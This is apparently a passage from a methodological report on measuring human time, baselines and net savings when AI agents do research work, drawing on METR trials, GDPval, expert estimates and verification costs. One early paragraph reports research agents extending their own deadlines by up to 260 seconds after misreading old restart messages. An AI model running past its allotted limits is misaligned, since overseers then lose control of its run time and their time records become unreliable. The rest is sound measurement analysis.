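Hickey's paper argues that machine-checked proof lets one person direct a great deal of AI work, so a lower figure suited him. He therefore removed keystrokes only where he had proof, except for those 4 minutes, for which he said he had none. Other teams should do the same. The error he found is likely to be worst in the most automated workflows, where agents send each other the most messages, and it would make the AI look more dependent on people than it is.

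Fujimura kept automated messages from being mistaken for human advice by having a separate management agent send and record them all. Over the five runs, this agent restarted the research agents 12 times after usage limits and twice after other stops, and forwarded five reviews. The research agents kept time less reliably. In three runs, an agent mistook an old restart message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from the management records.

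Extrapolating Hickey's total for the last five days to all 37 days of the project would give about 284 hours, but that estimate would be unreliable because those days weren't typical. In the first days he swapped model configurations by hand for every design run and stayed attentive through the nights. By the final week the agents worked through the night on their own. But his transcripts show that his engagement grew over the five weeks, as he moved from operating the system to deciding what it should prove and build. Anyone who looked only at his hours would therefore have mistakenly concluded that the agents were becoming less autonomous.

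### Commits that landed without human contact

For that reason, Hickey also measured how much the agents got done while he was silent. A silence window is the time between consecutive human contacts with any of the project's agents. He counted the commits (saved changes to the project's files) made in silence windows of different lengths over the whole campaign, excluding those from before the earliest readable transcript.

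| Length of silence window | Share of commits, mathematics | Share of commits, compiler and chip |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 hour | 43.0% | 24.4% |
| At least 4 hours | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| At least 8 hours | 8.8% | One commit |

The longest silence that contained any commits lasted 20 hours and 56 minutes. In that time the agents made 26 commits and added 12,310 lines of machine-checkable mathematics.

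These figures show something about autonomy that total hours can't, and forgotten records are unlikely to inflate them because commits are timestamped automatically. But silence means only that Hickey sent no instructions, and he might have been reading or planning the next day's work. He had also settled the designs beforehand, and other agents had tried to find faults in them, so the agents were carrying out an existing plan.

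The shares of commits are also hard to judge without knowing how much of the campaign fell in silences of an hour or more. If those silences took up 43% of the time, the agents committed as often alone as they did with Hickey there. If they took up 70%, the agents committed considerably less often without him. Anyone who publishes figures like these should give the share of time next to the share of commits. Commits also vary in size, and agents can split one change into ten.

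### A ratio that did not survive a second run

Partway through the project, Hickey measured the ratio of the cost of verification to the cost of the work itself and shared it internally. He withdrew it the same day, after a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52. One of his three runs fell within the range of 10 to 100 times that the original claim had ruled out. The project's records now include an instruction never to quote such a ratio again.

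Hickey found the problem because he could repeat the measurement. A team can't rerun a person's working week, because that person would already know the answer. It can instead record the same week in two ways, for example with a diary and with transcript windows, and publish both totals. If the totals differ by a factor of two, a speed ratio based on either is uncertain by at least that much.

### Automatic time tracking

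In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed software that would monitor researchers' screens and use AI to sort their time into eight kinds of ordinary research work and three kinds of work with AI. They nickname it "AI-powered Toggl", after a commercial time-tracking app. A company would report the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each activity, and track those shares over time.

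Continuous tracking would catch the two-minute prompts that diaries miss, and it would count reading even when nobody types. It could also cover a whole company, which would cost too much to label by hand. Chan and colleagues admit that it would miss thinking done away from the screen and couldn't measure mental effort. An hour spent checking an unfamiliar proof would look the same as an hour skimming a summary. The shares could also shift because the company changed its priorities.

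Percentages don't show review hours per result, though. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week reviewing AI output and produces one accepted result. A year later, the researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on review and produces three. The share of time spent on review has doubled, but review time per result has fallen from 10 hours to under 7. The company would also need to publish total hours and the number of accepted results.

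Privacy is the harder problem, because software that can recognise a code review can also read a message to a doctor or a complaint about a manager. Chan and colleagues warn that employees may object and that detailed figures could reveal a company's strategy. They list managing privacy among the work still to be done. Objections can also make the records less accurate, because people who dislike the software may do their thinking on another device that it doesn't monitor.

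One option is for an AI to label the activities on the researcher's own computer, with the images deleted straight away and only the daily totals shared. But then nobody outside can check whether the labels are correct. METR could check its human labellers' work because it had kept the videos.

As a compromise on sharing transcripts, Zhu and colleagues published the timestamp and length of each message under pseudonyms and removed the text. Outsiders can use such data to recalculate human time with any window or cut-off, but they can't tell steering from repair. If regulators were to rely on the figures, an auditor could also record and label a sample week from researchers who had agreed to it. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive figures only with a small group, such as outside auditors or key government officials.

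### Attention split across several agents

All these methods become less reliable when one person supervises several agents at once. One of the seven METR staff averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at the same time on active days, while the other six averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. In a larger trial that began in August 2025, some developers struggled to report how long a task took because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran (METR, 2026). METR concluded that its time data were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

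Running agents in parallel turns waiting time into active supervision, according to *ParallelPilot* (2026), which draws on interviews with 14 people and an experiment with 16. With a tool for keeping track of their agents, participants ran more of them at once and finished more tasks, but some felt they knew the code less well. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), one participant described "skipping between conversations" to keep up with several agents.

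METR's rule of counting each window once gives a sensible total for the person but doesn't show which result the time belongs to. Suppose a researcher supervises three agents for an hour, each working on a different result, and sends 12 messages to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Dividing the hour by messages gives the results 48, 8 and 4 minutes. An equal split gives them 20 minutes each. Counting the whole hour towards each result turns one hour of work into three. The researcher may have spent half the hour reading the third agent's proof before sending that single message.

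Adding up hours across the whole programme of work avoids some of this. Calculating hours per result requires only the programme's total, so nobody has to divide the hour if all three agents belong to the same programme. The total also includes the minutes people lose getting back into a task after switching. But if the second agent was working for another project, or the researcher was answering unrelated email during that hour, somebody still has to split the time.

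Software design can also distort the record. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* tests Sidecar, a system that gives people something useful to do while an agent works. With Sidecar, participants spent less time away from the agent's browser tab. A tracker that counted time on that tab would have recorded more human time, even though the agent needed no more help.

Nobody has yet solved the problem of recording which result a supervisor is working on. A screen recording shows which window is open, but someone can look at one agent's output while thinking about another's. Asking people at random moments which result they are working on would be more accurate, but it would interrupt them. With 100 prompts, the estimate for a result that took 30% of someone's attention would usually fall between 21% and 39%. That is accurate enough for dividing up a month's work, but an afternoon is too short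 to collect enough answers.

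## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

Baseline hours, the time the work would have taken without AI, can't be recorded the way charged hours can, because nobody worked them. They have to be guessed or estimated from similar work.

Errors in the baseline also affect the estimated saving more, because the baseline is usually the larger number. In the earlier example, the analysis has 40 baseline hours and 12 charged hours. If the charged hours are off by half in either direction, the net saving is between 22 and 34 hours, while the same percentage error in the baseline gives a range of 8 to 48 hours.

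A baseline also depends on who would have done the work, how well they knew the subject, how thoroughly they would have checked it, and what counts as working without AI. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, those working "without AI" could still use search engines, some of which use AI.

Some research has no usable baseline. The AdaBoost question that Wang answered had been open since 2012, and nobody knows how many more hours specialists would have needed. The baseline for such a result should be "unknown". For other work, the baseline can come from a randomised trial, a similar past project, an expert's estimate or an AI model that reads the records of the work.

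### METR's 2025 trial

A randomised trial comes closest to observing the baseline, because people do some of the work without AI. The 16 developers in METR's trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, 136 of the 246 in total. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

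Fixing the list first meant that AI couldn't change which tasks METR counted. Some other studies count lines of code or completed changes, and Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. The choice of measure is a wider problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) identified 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, though a single study typically used five.

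The trial's 19% slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts also helped correct the estimate of the slowdown. Comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by what the developers had forecast before the random assignment. Adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. For tasks done without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, even though they were wrong about whether AI would help. Asking people beforehand how long a task would take by hand is therefore better than asking them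 afterwards how much time AI saved.

When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and their screens were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the task by hand.

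The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, and even then it may not have applied to people new to a project. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and they slowed down more on familiar kinds of tasks.

Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that people produce the same thing with and without AI. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. The difference could be chance, and more code isn't necessarily better. But if AI led them to do more on each task, the time they took without AI is a baseline for a smaller amount of work.

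### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both included no effect.

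METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

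Withholding a single task can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 38 with AI, a speed ratio of about 1.5. If the developer withholds the tenth task, both totals are 36 hours and AI seems to make no difference.

This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 2025 result may therefore also have made AI look somewhat less helpful than it was.

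Another problem was that some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task. The time records were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, as the previous section described.

METR's proposed remedies include running shorter trials with better pay, giving everyone the same task, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last would remove most of developers' reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. All of these trials will become harder to run as AI improves, because participants will lose more time by working without it.

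METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did not require anyone to work without AI. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output in the same working time. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

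This design prevents people from choosing tasks that suit the AI, and it fits research better than a list of software bugs does. But it can't provide baseline hours, because nobody worked without AI. A laboratory could multiply such ratios from one model to the next, but the first comparison would still need a trial without AI, and the errors in each ratio would compound.

### Matched past projects

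A team can also look up how long similar work took before it started using AI. If the team kept records, they show the hours actually spent, and nobody has to work without AI now for comparison.

A fair match is hard to find because research projects are rarely repeated. A team that has already done one analysis will usually do the next one faster, so an old project may make the baseline too high. The team may also choose a project that went badly, perhaps without meaning to, because people remember those best. To avoid this, it should choose several past projects before the AI starts, all with the same type of question and standard of checking as the new one. If three comparable analyses took 25, 40 and 70 hours, the team should use 25 to 70 hours as the baseline, rather than pick whichever figure seems most plausible after seeing the AI's result.

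With enough data, researchers can allow for changes that would have happened without AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work from 718 firms that began using AI tools at different times. They compared how work changed at firms adopting AI with how it changed at other firms over the same period. They found that AI made coding more productive, but that total output rose by less. For AI agents, they attribute this difference to delays in reviewing code.

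The comparison is only fair if the firms would have followed similar trends without AI, which may not be true if the fastest-improving firms adopted AI first. It also estimates an average effect across many firms, so a laboratory can't use it to estimate how long one particular proof or experiment would have taken.

### Estimates by experts

Most accounts of AI-produced research rely on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* describes using an AI agent to reproduce published experiments in three fields on FABRIC, an international network of computers for research. The researchers based this estimate on their memory of similar work. The last column of the table below shows what the ratio would be if they remembered that work as taking twice as long as it did.

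| Field | Hours with AI | Estimated hours without AI | Speed ratio | Ratio if the estimate is twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic control | 12 | 70 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Molecular dynamics | 6 | 25 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Genomics | 10 | 60 | 6 | 3 |

The researchers summarize their estimates as a roughly four- to sixfold reduction in effort, but they don't present this as a measured speed-up. They warn that the baselines may be too high because the same people estimated them and ran the AI work. The baselines would have to be about six times too high for the saving to disappear in every field, so AI probably did save time, though the amount is much less certain.

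The baseline also has to cover the same work as the charged hours. In the networking case, the team didn't finish testing two newer versions of the traffic-control method. If the 70-hour baseline is for a complete reproduction, it is too high for the part they finished.

Outside reviewers made the estimates for the system that searches wearable-device data for signs of disease. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* reports 34 estimates from a panel of 15 experts, who had read the AI's manuscripts without knowing which system wrote them. The experts estimated each of the six stages of the work separately. Their average estimates were 7.8 days for writing the paper, 7.6 for building the statistical models and 7.1 for preparing the data, and the total for all stages was the 37 days mentioned earlier.

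These reviewers had less reason than the FABRIC team to exaggerate, but they also knew less about the work. Their research experience ranged from none to 19 years, and their totals varied widely. Averaging reduces the effect of such differences, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most reviewers make. The 34 estimates also weren't independent, since they came from only 15 people.

On average, the reviewers would have kept only 57% of a manuscript in a revision. If the 37 days cover a finished study, the charged hours should include the time needed to finish the AI's draft. Estimating by stage helps because a team can leave out any stage the AI didn't complete properly.

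Neither study timed anyone doing the same work by hand. The ideal estimator would have the FABRIC team's knowledge and the reviewers' distance from the result, as might a specialist from another group who has recently done similar work.

### AI judges reading transcripts

Asking experts about every project takes time, so METR tried using AI to make the estimates. In its study of seven staff members' coding transcripts, one model summarised each transcript. Another, GPT-5, identified the requests that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same output without AI. METR also counted the staff members' working time from the transcripts.

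Failed requests and agent configuration added nothing to the no-AI baseline, but the time the person spent on them still counted as time spent with AI.

METR divided these baselines by the recorded human time. The resulting savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people, and the person who ran the most agents at once had the highest.

METR tested the judge against 34 human estimates. On average, it came within a factor of two or three, with some larger misses. An estimate of 40 hours could therefore easily mean anything from 15 to 100 hours. The judge was better at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But 26 of the 34 human estimates came from staff guessing about their own AI-assisted work, and one person made the other eight from the finished code and task descriptions. The test therefore measures how well the judge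 agrees with people, who may be wrong themselves.

METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons:

- The judge gave a longer time than the human estimator in most of the 34 cases.
- It tended to count work as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't see when a later session undid or repeated the work.
- Staff usually do tasks they specialise in, so they would need less time than the engineer the judge had in mind.
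- When several staff members estimated their own savings on a few working days, all their figures were lower than the judge's.
- Staff also did work without AI. Someone who codes for four hours with a savings factor of 4 and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall factor of only 2.5.

The bound is soft because some errors could mean the true value lies beyond it. For instance, the same person might have saved even more time using AI for tasks other than coding, which the transcripts didn't cover.

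Adding more AI judges doesn't settle how many hours a task would have taken. The research group Epoch AI had three leading models estimate how long changes to one of OpenAI's public code projects would have taken by hand. The models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In a test on 20 changes, having the models think for longer changed the median estimate by only about 10%. AI judges are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating how many hours a team saved.

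### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

Even an accurate baseline can overstate what AI contributed. Suppose a researcher uses an AI agent to build an interactive tool for browsing her results. It takes 2 hours of her time and would have taken 22 without AI, so the net saving appears to be 20 hours and the speed ratio is 11. But without AI she would have looked at the results in a spreadsheet and never built the tool. She hasn't gained 20 hours, and she has spent 2 that she would otherwise have had for something else. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how useful the tool is.

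Task substitution occurs when people change what they work on because AI has made some tasks quicker. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value tasks that people do only because AI made them quick. In the transcript study, one person reviewed eight pieces of finished code and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those pieces made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. For someone with a savings factor of 10, removing 47% of the baseline would reduce the factor to 5.3. This calculation assumes the extra work has no value, so if the other estimates are right, the real factor is between 5.3 and 10.

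METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift and gives the example of a software engineer who works an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. The engineer spends half the day on each kind of work in either case, so a day's output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. METR measures the value of a day's work in this example as the square root of the product of the two counts, which rewards a balance between them.

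| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks (time for the old day's work without AI ÷ with AI) | 8 ÷ 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Uplift in value (value of a day with AI ÷ without AI) | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Uplift on new tasks (time for the new day's work without AI ÷ with AI) | 24 ÷ 8 | 3 |

Estimating baseline hours from the finished result measures uplift on new tasks, which is the highest of the three uplift measures. By this estimate, the engineer's one day of work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer seems to have saved 16 hours. But without AI, the engineer would never have spent 24 hours on that mix of work.

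*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general model behind this ordering, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering also depends on the person knowing how much AI helps with each task, and METR's 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that people know this. If they badly misjudge how much AI helps, they may spend more time on tasks where it doesn't, and uplift on new tasks could then be the lowest of the three.

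An account should not exclude all the work that a team would not have done without AI. AI might let a team repeat an analysis on thirty datasets when it could previously manage only three, and the extra checks could be the most valuable part of the project. The account should mark this work and let readers decide how valuable it is.

In METR's May 2026 survey, conducted between February and April, 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students, estimated how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate for speed was 3 times, but the medians for the three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Over a 40-hour week, a factor of 3 implies that the work would have taken 120 hours without AI, a saving of 80 hours. A factor of 1.4 to 2 implies that equally valuable work would have taken 56 to 80 hours, a saving of 16 to 40 hours.

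The survey is better evidence for the gap than for the size of the gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI may have been more likely to respond. Two of the value questions should have given roughly matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

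### How to set a baseline

A team can avoid the worst of these problems with a few steps:

1. Set the baseline before the AI starts. Write down the intended result, the standard for accepting it, who would do the work without AI and which tools they could use. Estimate each stage separately, and include the dead ends that person would probably run into.
2. Get two independent estimates. At least one should come from someone who has done similar work but has no stake in the AI project. Neither estimator should see the other's figure or any AI output. Recorded hours from similar past projects can replace one of the estimates. An AI judge can provide a third, but it shouldn't replace a person who knows the work.
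3. Report a range. Keep both estimates, and calculate the saving and the speed ratio from each. If one is more than three times the other, ask both people what they assumed, because they may have had different results in mind.
4. Mark the work that nobody would otherwise have done. Report the saving with and without it.

Research often changes direction, so the result may not be the one the team planned. In that case, the estimators should make a new estimate for the actual result, and the team should publish it alongside the original and say that it was made later. The team can also do a few small, randomly chosen tasks without AI to see whether the estimators tend to guess too high or too low.

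Suppose one person estimates that an analysis would take 30 hours without AI, and another estimates 60. The first estimate includes 10 hours, and the second 20, for an interactive tool that the team wouldn't have built by hand. The project then takes 12 charged hours.

| | Baseline hours | Net saving | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the work | 30 to 60 | 18 to 48 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Without credit for the tool | 20 to 40 | 8 to 28 | 1.7 to 3.3 |

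The charged hours are 12 in both rows, because the team spent that time whether or not the tool was worth building.

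## Calculating the net gain

Once a project is finished, a team can calculate the net saving by subtracting the charged hours from the baseline. To decide beforehand whether to give a task to an AI, the team also needs to estimate the chance that the AI will succeed, because someone has to make up for the failures.

### Expected hours for one task

Suppose a task would take a person *B* hours by hand. Giving it to an AI takes *p* hours of steering and *r* hours of review, and the output is good enough with probability *q*. If it isn't, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. The steering and review happen every time, but the redo happens only after a failure, so

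expected human time = *p* + *r* + (1 − *q*)*B*

Subtracting this from the baseline gives

expected net saving = *qB* − (*p* + *r*)

Delegation saves time on average only when *p* + *r*, the hours spent on steering and review, is less than *qB*, the AI's success rate times the hours the task takes by hand. If the task takes 8 hours by hand and the AI succeeds half the time, the limit is 4 hours of steering and review. At a success rate of 25% the limit falls to 2 hours, and at 90% it rises to 7.2.

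If steering and review take 1.5 hours on an 8-hour task, a success saves 6.5 hours and a failure wastes 1.5. At a 50% success rate, the average saving is 2.5 hours, so counting only the successes overstates it by 4 hours per task.

People often repair a faulty draft instead of starting again. If the repair takes *f* hours, *f* replaces *B* in the last term of the expected time. In the example, a 2-hour repair raises the limit on steering and review time from 4 hours to 7.

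Setup and verification lower the limit. Suppose the task's share of the setup is *s* hours, and output that passes review then needs *v* hours of verification. If the person redoes failures by hand, and review catches all of them, delegation pays only when

*s* + *p* + *r* < *q*(*B* − *v*)

With 2 hours of verification, the 8-hour task can absorb 3 hours of setup, steering and review, not 4.

The break-even rule also applies to retrying after a failure. A second attempt takes another *p* + *r* hours and has a chance of avoiding *B* hours of manual work. If the first attempt was worth making, so is the second, provided the chance of success is still the same, but it is often lower. For example, an AI that can always do half the tasks and never the other half succeeds on 50% of first attempts and on none of the retries.

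### OpenAI's review-and-redo calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025) applied nearly the same formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. In this OpenAI benchmark, professionals compare an AI's work with an experienced person's without being told which is which.

The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, by the experts' own reports, which other professionals checked. Reviewing the AI's work took 109 minutes, which OpenAI measured from the time graders spent on a task they hadn't seen before. An AI draft counted as a success if the grader preferred it to the expert's work. Patwardhan and colleagues also added the AI's running time, which was only a few minutes. For GPT-5, the expected time was

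4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the person 1.12 times as fast as an unaided expert.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Expert time ÷ AI running time | Speed ratio, one try and then by hand | Speed ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

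The break-even rule explains the first row. GPT-4o's success rate times the baseline is about 51 minutes, but each attempt takes 110 minutes, so every extra attempt increases the time lost. Judged by running time alone, GPT-4o would be the best of the four.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions, because the benchmark supplies them with full context. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task on average, so a person who spent longer than that on the instructions would lose time. Shorter instructions would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length on average.

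The success rate depends heavily on the standard of acceptance. Other professionals rated a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the expert's version. They judged roughly 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and the rest usable or even better than the expert's version. If every usable draft counted as a success, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 80%, and the speed ratio would rise to about 2.2. A team could double its apparent gain by accepting weaker work, which is one more reason to set the standard first.

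Using averages also overstates the saving. OpenAI's figures match the average failure rate multiplied by the average task length, but the models won most often on short tasks, where a success saves the least. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks, with an equal number of each. Multiplying the average success rate of 50% by the average length of 7 hours suggests that the AI avoids 3.5 hours of manual work per task, but the true figure is 2 hours.

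Other omissions have the opposite effect. The calculation doesn't include the review of the human expert's work or allow for the expert's failures, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people would learn to write better prompts and review faster on later tries. They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the rated failures.

These models are now old. *Management as AI superpower*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, updates the calculation for GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time, and estimates a saving of about 3 hours on a seven-hour task. OpenAI's measured times lead to the same result, since 72% of 404 minutes is 291, and subtracting 109 minutes of review leaves 182. This rate counts ties as successes, so it is more generous than the rates in the table. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my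 job*, the effect on the economy stayed muted even after GPT-5.2 matched the experts. In an ordinary office, people must spend time working out what a job requires, whereas the benchmark's tasks come with that work already done.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The break-even rule assumes that reviewers catch every failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what happens when they don't. The chance of catching an error, *φ*, rises with the effort a worker puts into checking, though each further bit of effort adds less. Since people redo the work only when they notice that it is wrong,

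expected human time = *p* + *r* + (1 − *q*)*φB*

Missed errors lower the average human time. On the 8-hour task with 1.5 hours of steering and review, a reviewer who catches every error spends 5.5 hours on average, and one who catches half spends 3.5. The apparent saving rises from 2.5 hours to 4.5, but a quarter of the results are wrong.

The account should also include the time that wrong results take up later. If each one eventually takes *L* hours of someone's time, this adds (1 − *q*)(1 − *φ*)*L* hours per task. With *L* at 20 hours, the addition is 5 hours, which turns the apparent saving of 4.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. *L* is hard to estimate in advance, so a team may prefer to report the expected share of wrong results next to the saving.

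The model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. A worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all tasks of a given kind or none. A slightly better AI, or a slightly different skill at spotting errors, can switch a worker from doing the job by hand to delegating it, or from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. Charged hours could therefore fall sharply without a large advance in AI.

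### The cost of sorting good output from bad

Researchers often let an AI attempt many problems and keep whatever works, with no plan to do the failed tasks by hand. The redo term then disappears, but someone still has to find the good results. If reviewing a candidate takes *r* hours and a share *q* of candidates are good, the review time per good result is *r* ÷ *q*.

Google DeepMind's run of its agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems shows how much human review AI output can require. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the agent's built-in checker passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

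The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the responses and found that 137 of them were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13, or 6.5%, were correct answers to the intended problem.

If each candidate took an hour of expert time, screening all 200 would have taken 200 hours, or 15.4 hours for each of the 13 solutions. Nine of those solutions were already in the literature. If only new results count, screening would have taken 50 hours for each of the other four.

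The one-hour figure is an illustration, and the real work was very uneven. Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest step was the last, finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the right problem. If the first pass took half an hour for each of the 212 responses, and the last step took 20 hours for each of the 27, the total would be 646 hours, or about 50 hours per correct solution and 160 per new one.

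The team's counts of accepted results also fell during its own literature search, and fell further after it showed the solutions to outside experts and then published them. The number of new solutions dropped from a high of nine to four. At 200 hours of screening, that drop alone raises the time per new result from 22 hours to 50, so a calculation made before these corrections would have understated it.

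It is hard to tell whether the run saved any expert time. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions, with one possible exception, and 50 hours is a lot to spend on an easy problem. But nobody knew beforehand which of the 700 were easy. If specialists had looked at every problem for just one hour, they would have spent 175 hours for each of the four.

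Better machine filtering can reduce the time people spend sorting. Without Aletheia's own checker, people would have had to review up to 700 responses, or up to 54 hours of work per correct solution at the same assumed rate. *QED* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs for open problems and checks them with an AI verifier. In one configuration, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts then accepted all 17. At an hour per candidate, that is one hour of expert time per accepted proof. Without the verifier, it would have been up to 12.6 hours, depending on how many of the other 197 candidates were correct.

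Seventeen correct proofs out of seventeen accepted is still a small sample. If 15% of the proofs a verifier accepted were wrong, it would still produce a perfect run of seventeen about 6% of the time. The acceptance figures also don't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. Rejecting a correct proof doesn't add to the experts' hours, but it leaves fewer results over which to spread the team's setup and steering time.

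### How verification can hide progress

Even when all the output is good, a better AI may not reduce the total human time. Suppose a team uses one AI system on a project with a baseline of 100 hours, then uses a newer system on a matching project.

| Human hours | First system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 10 | 10 |
| Steering | 40 | 15 |
| Verification | 30 | 55 |
| **Charged human hours** | **80** | **80** |
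| Net saving | 20 | 20 |
| Speed ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both systems save 20 hours, but people spent 50 hours producing the result with the first system and only 25 with the newer one, which did far more of the work by itself. Anyone who saw only the net saving would conclude that AI had made no progress.

Verification time can rise like this for good reasons. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, more capable models can help with checking, but they may also produce more interconnected material for researchers to assess, or take the work into fields the researchers know less well. People who steered the first system for 40 hours also learned a lot about the result while doing so, whereas with the newer system they first see much of the argument when they check it.

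Checking might also take longer because the newer system makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to find. The hours alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the reason or the result is more ambitious and mostly right. A record of what the checkers found would help. If they found twelve serious errors in the first project and two in the second, the extra 25 hours probably reflect caution or unfamiliar material. If they found thirty in the second, the newer system has moved work from steering to checking without making the result more reliable.

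The comparison also depends on holding both systems' work to the same standard of acceptance. A team may check the newer system's work more thoroughly simply because it spent less time watching the work take shape. If the team checked the first system's work as thoroughly, the 30 hours might become 45, and the newer system would show a saving after all.

### The ceiling set by verification

With 55 hours of verification, the speed ratio on this project is

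100 ÷ (setup + steering + 55)

Setup and steering can't take less than zero hours, so with a 100-hour baseline and 55 hours of verification, the ratio can't exceed 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.82. This limit would hold even if the AI produced the result instantly from a one-sentence prompt. In general, the limit is the baseline divided by the verification time. If verification takes longer than the baseline, the project loses time however good the AI is at everything else.

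Computer engineers know a similar limit as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, writes it for a job in which producing a candidate design takes a fraction *f* of the original time. If AI makes that part *k* times faster and nothing else changes, then

speed ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *k*)

If producing the design takes 20% of the time, making that step 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and the limit is 1.25 however fast the step becomes. The 20% is illustrative. The formula assumes checking takes as long as before, so it overstates the gain in cases like the one above, where verification grew from 30 hours to 55.

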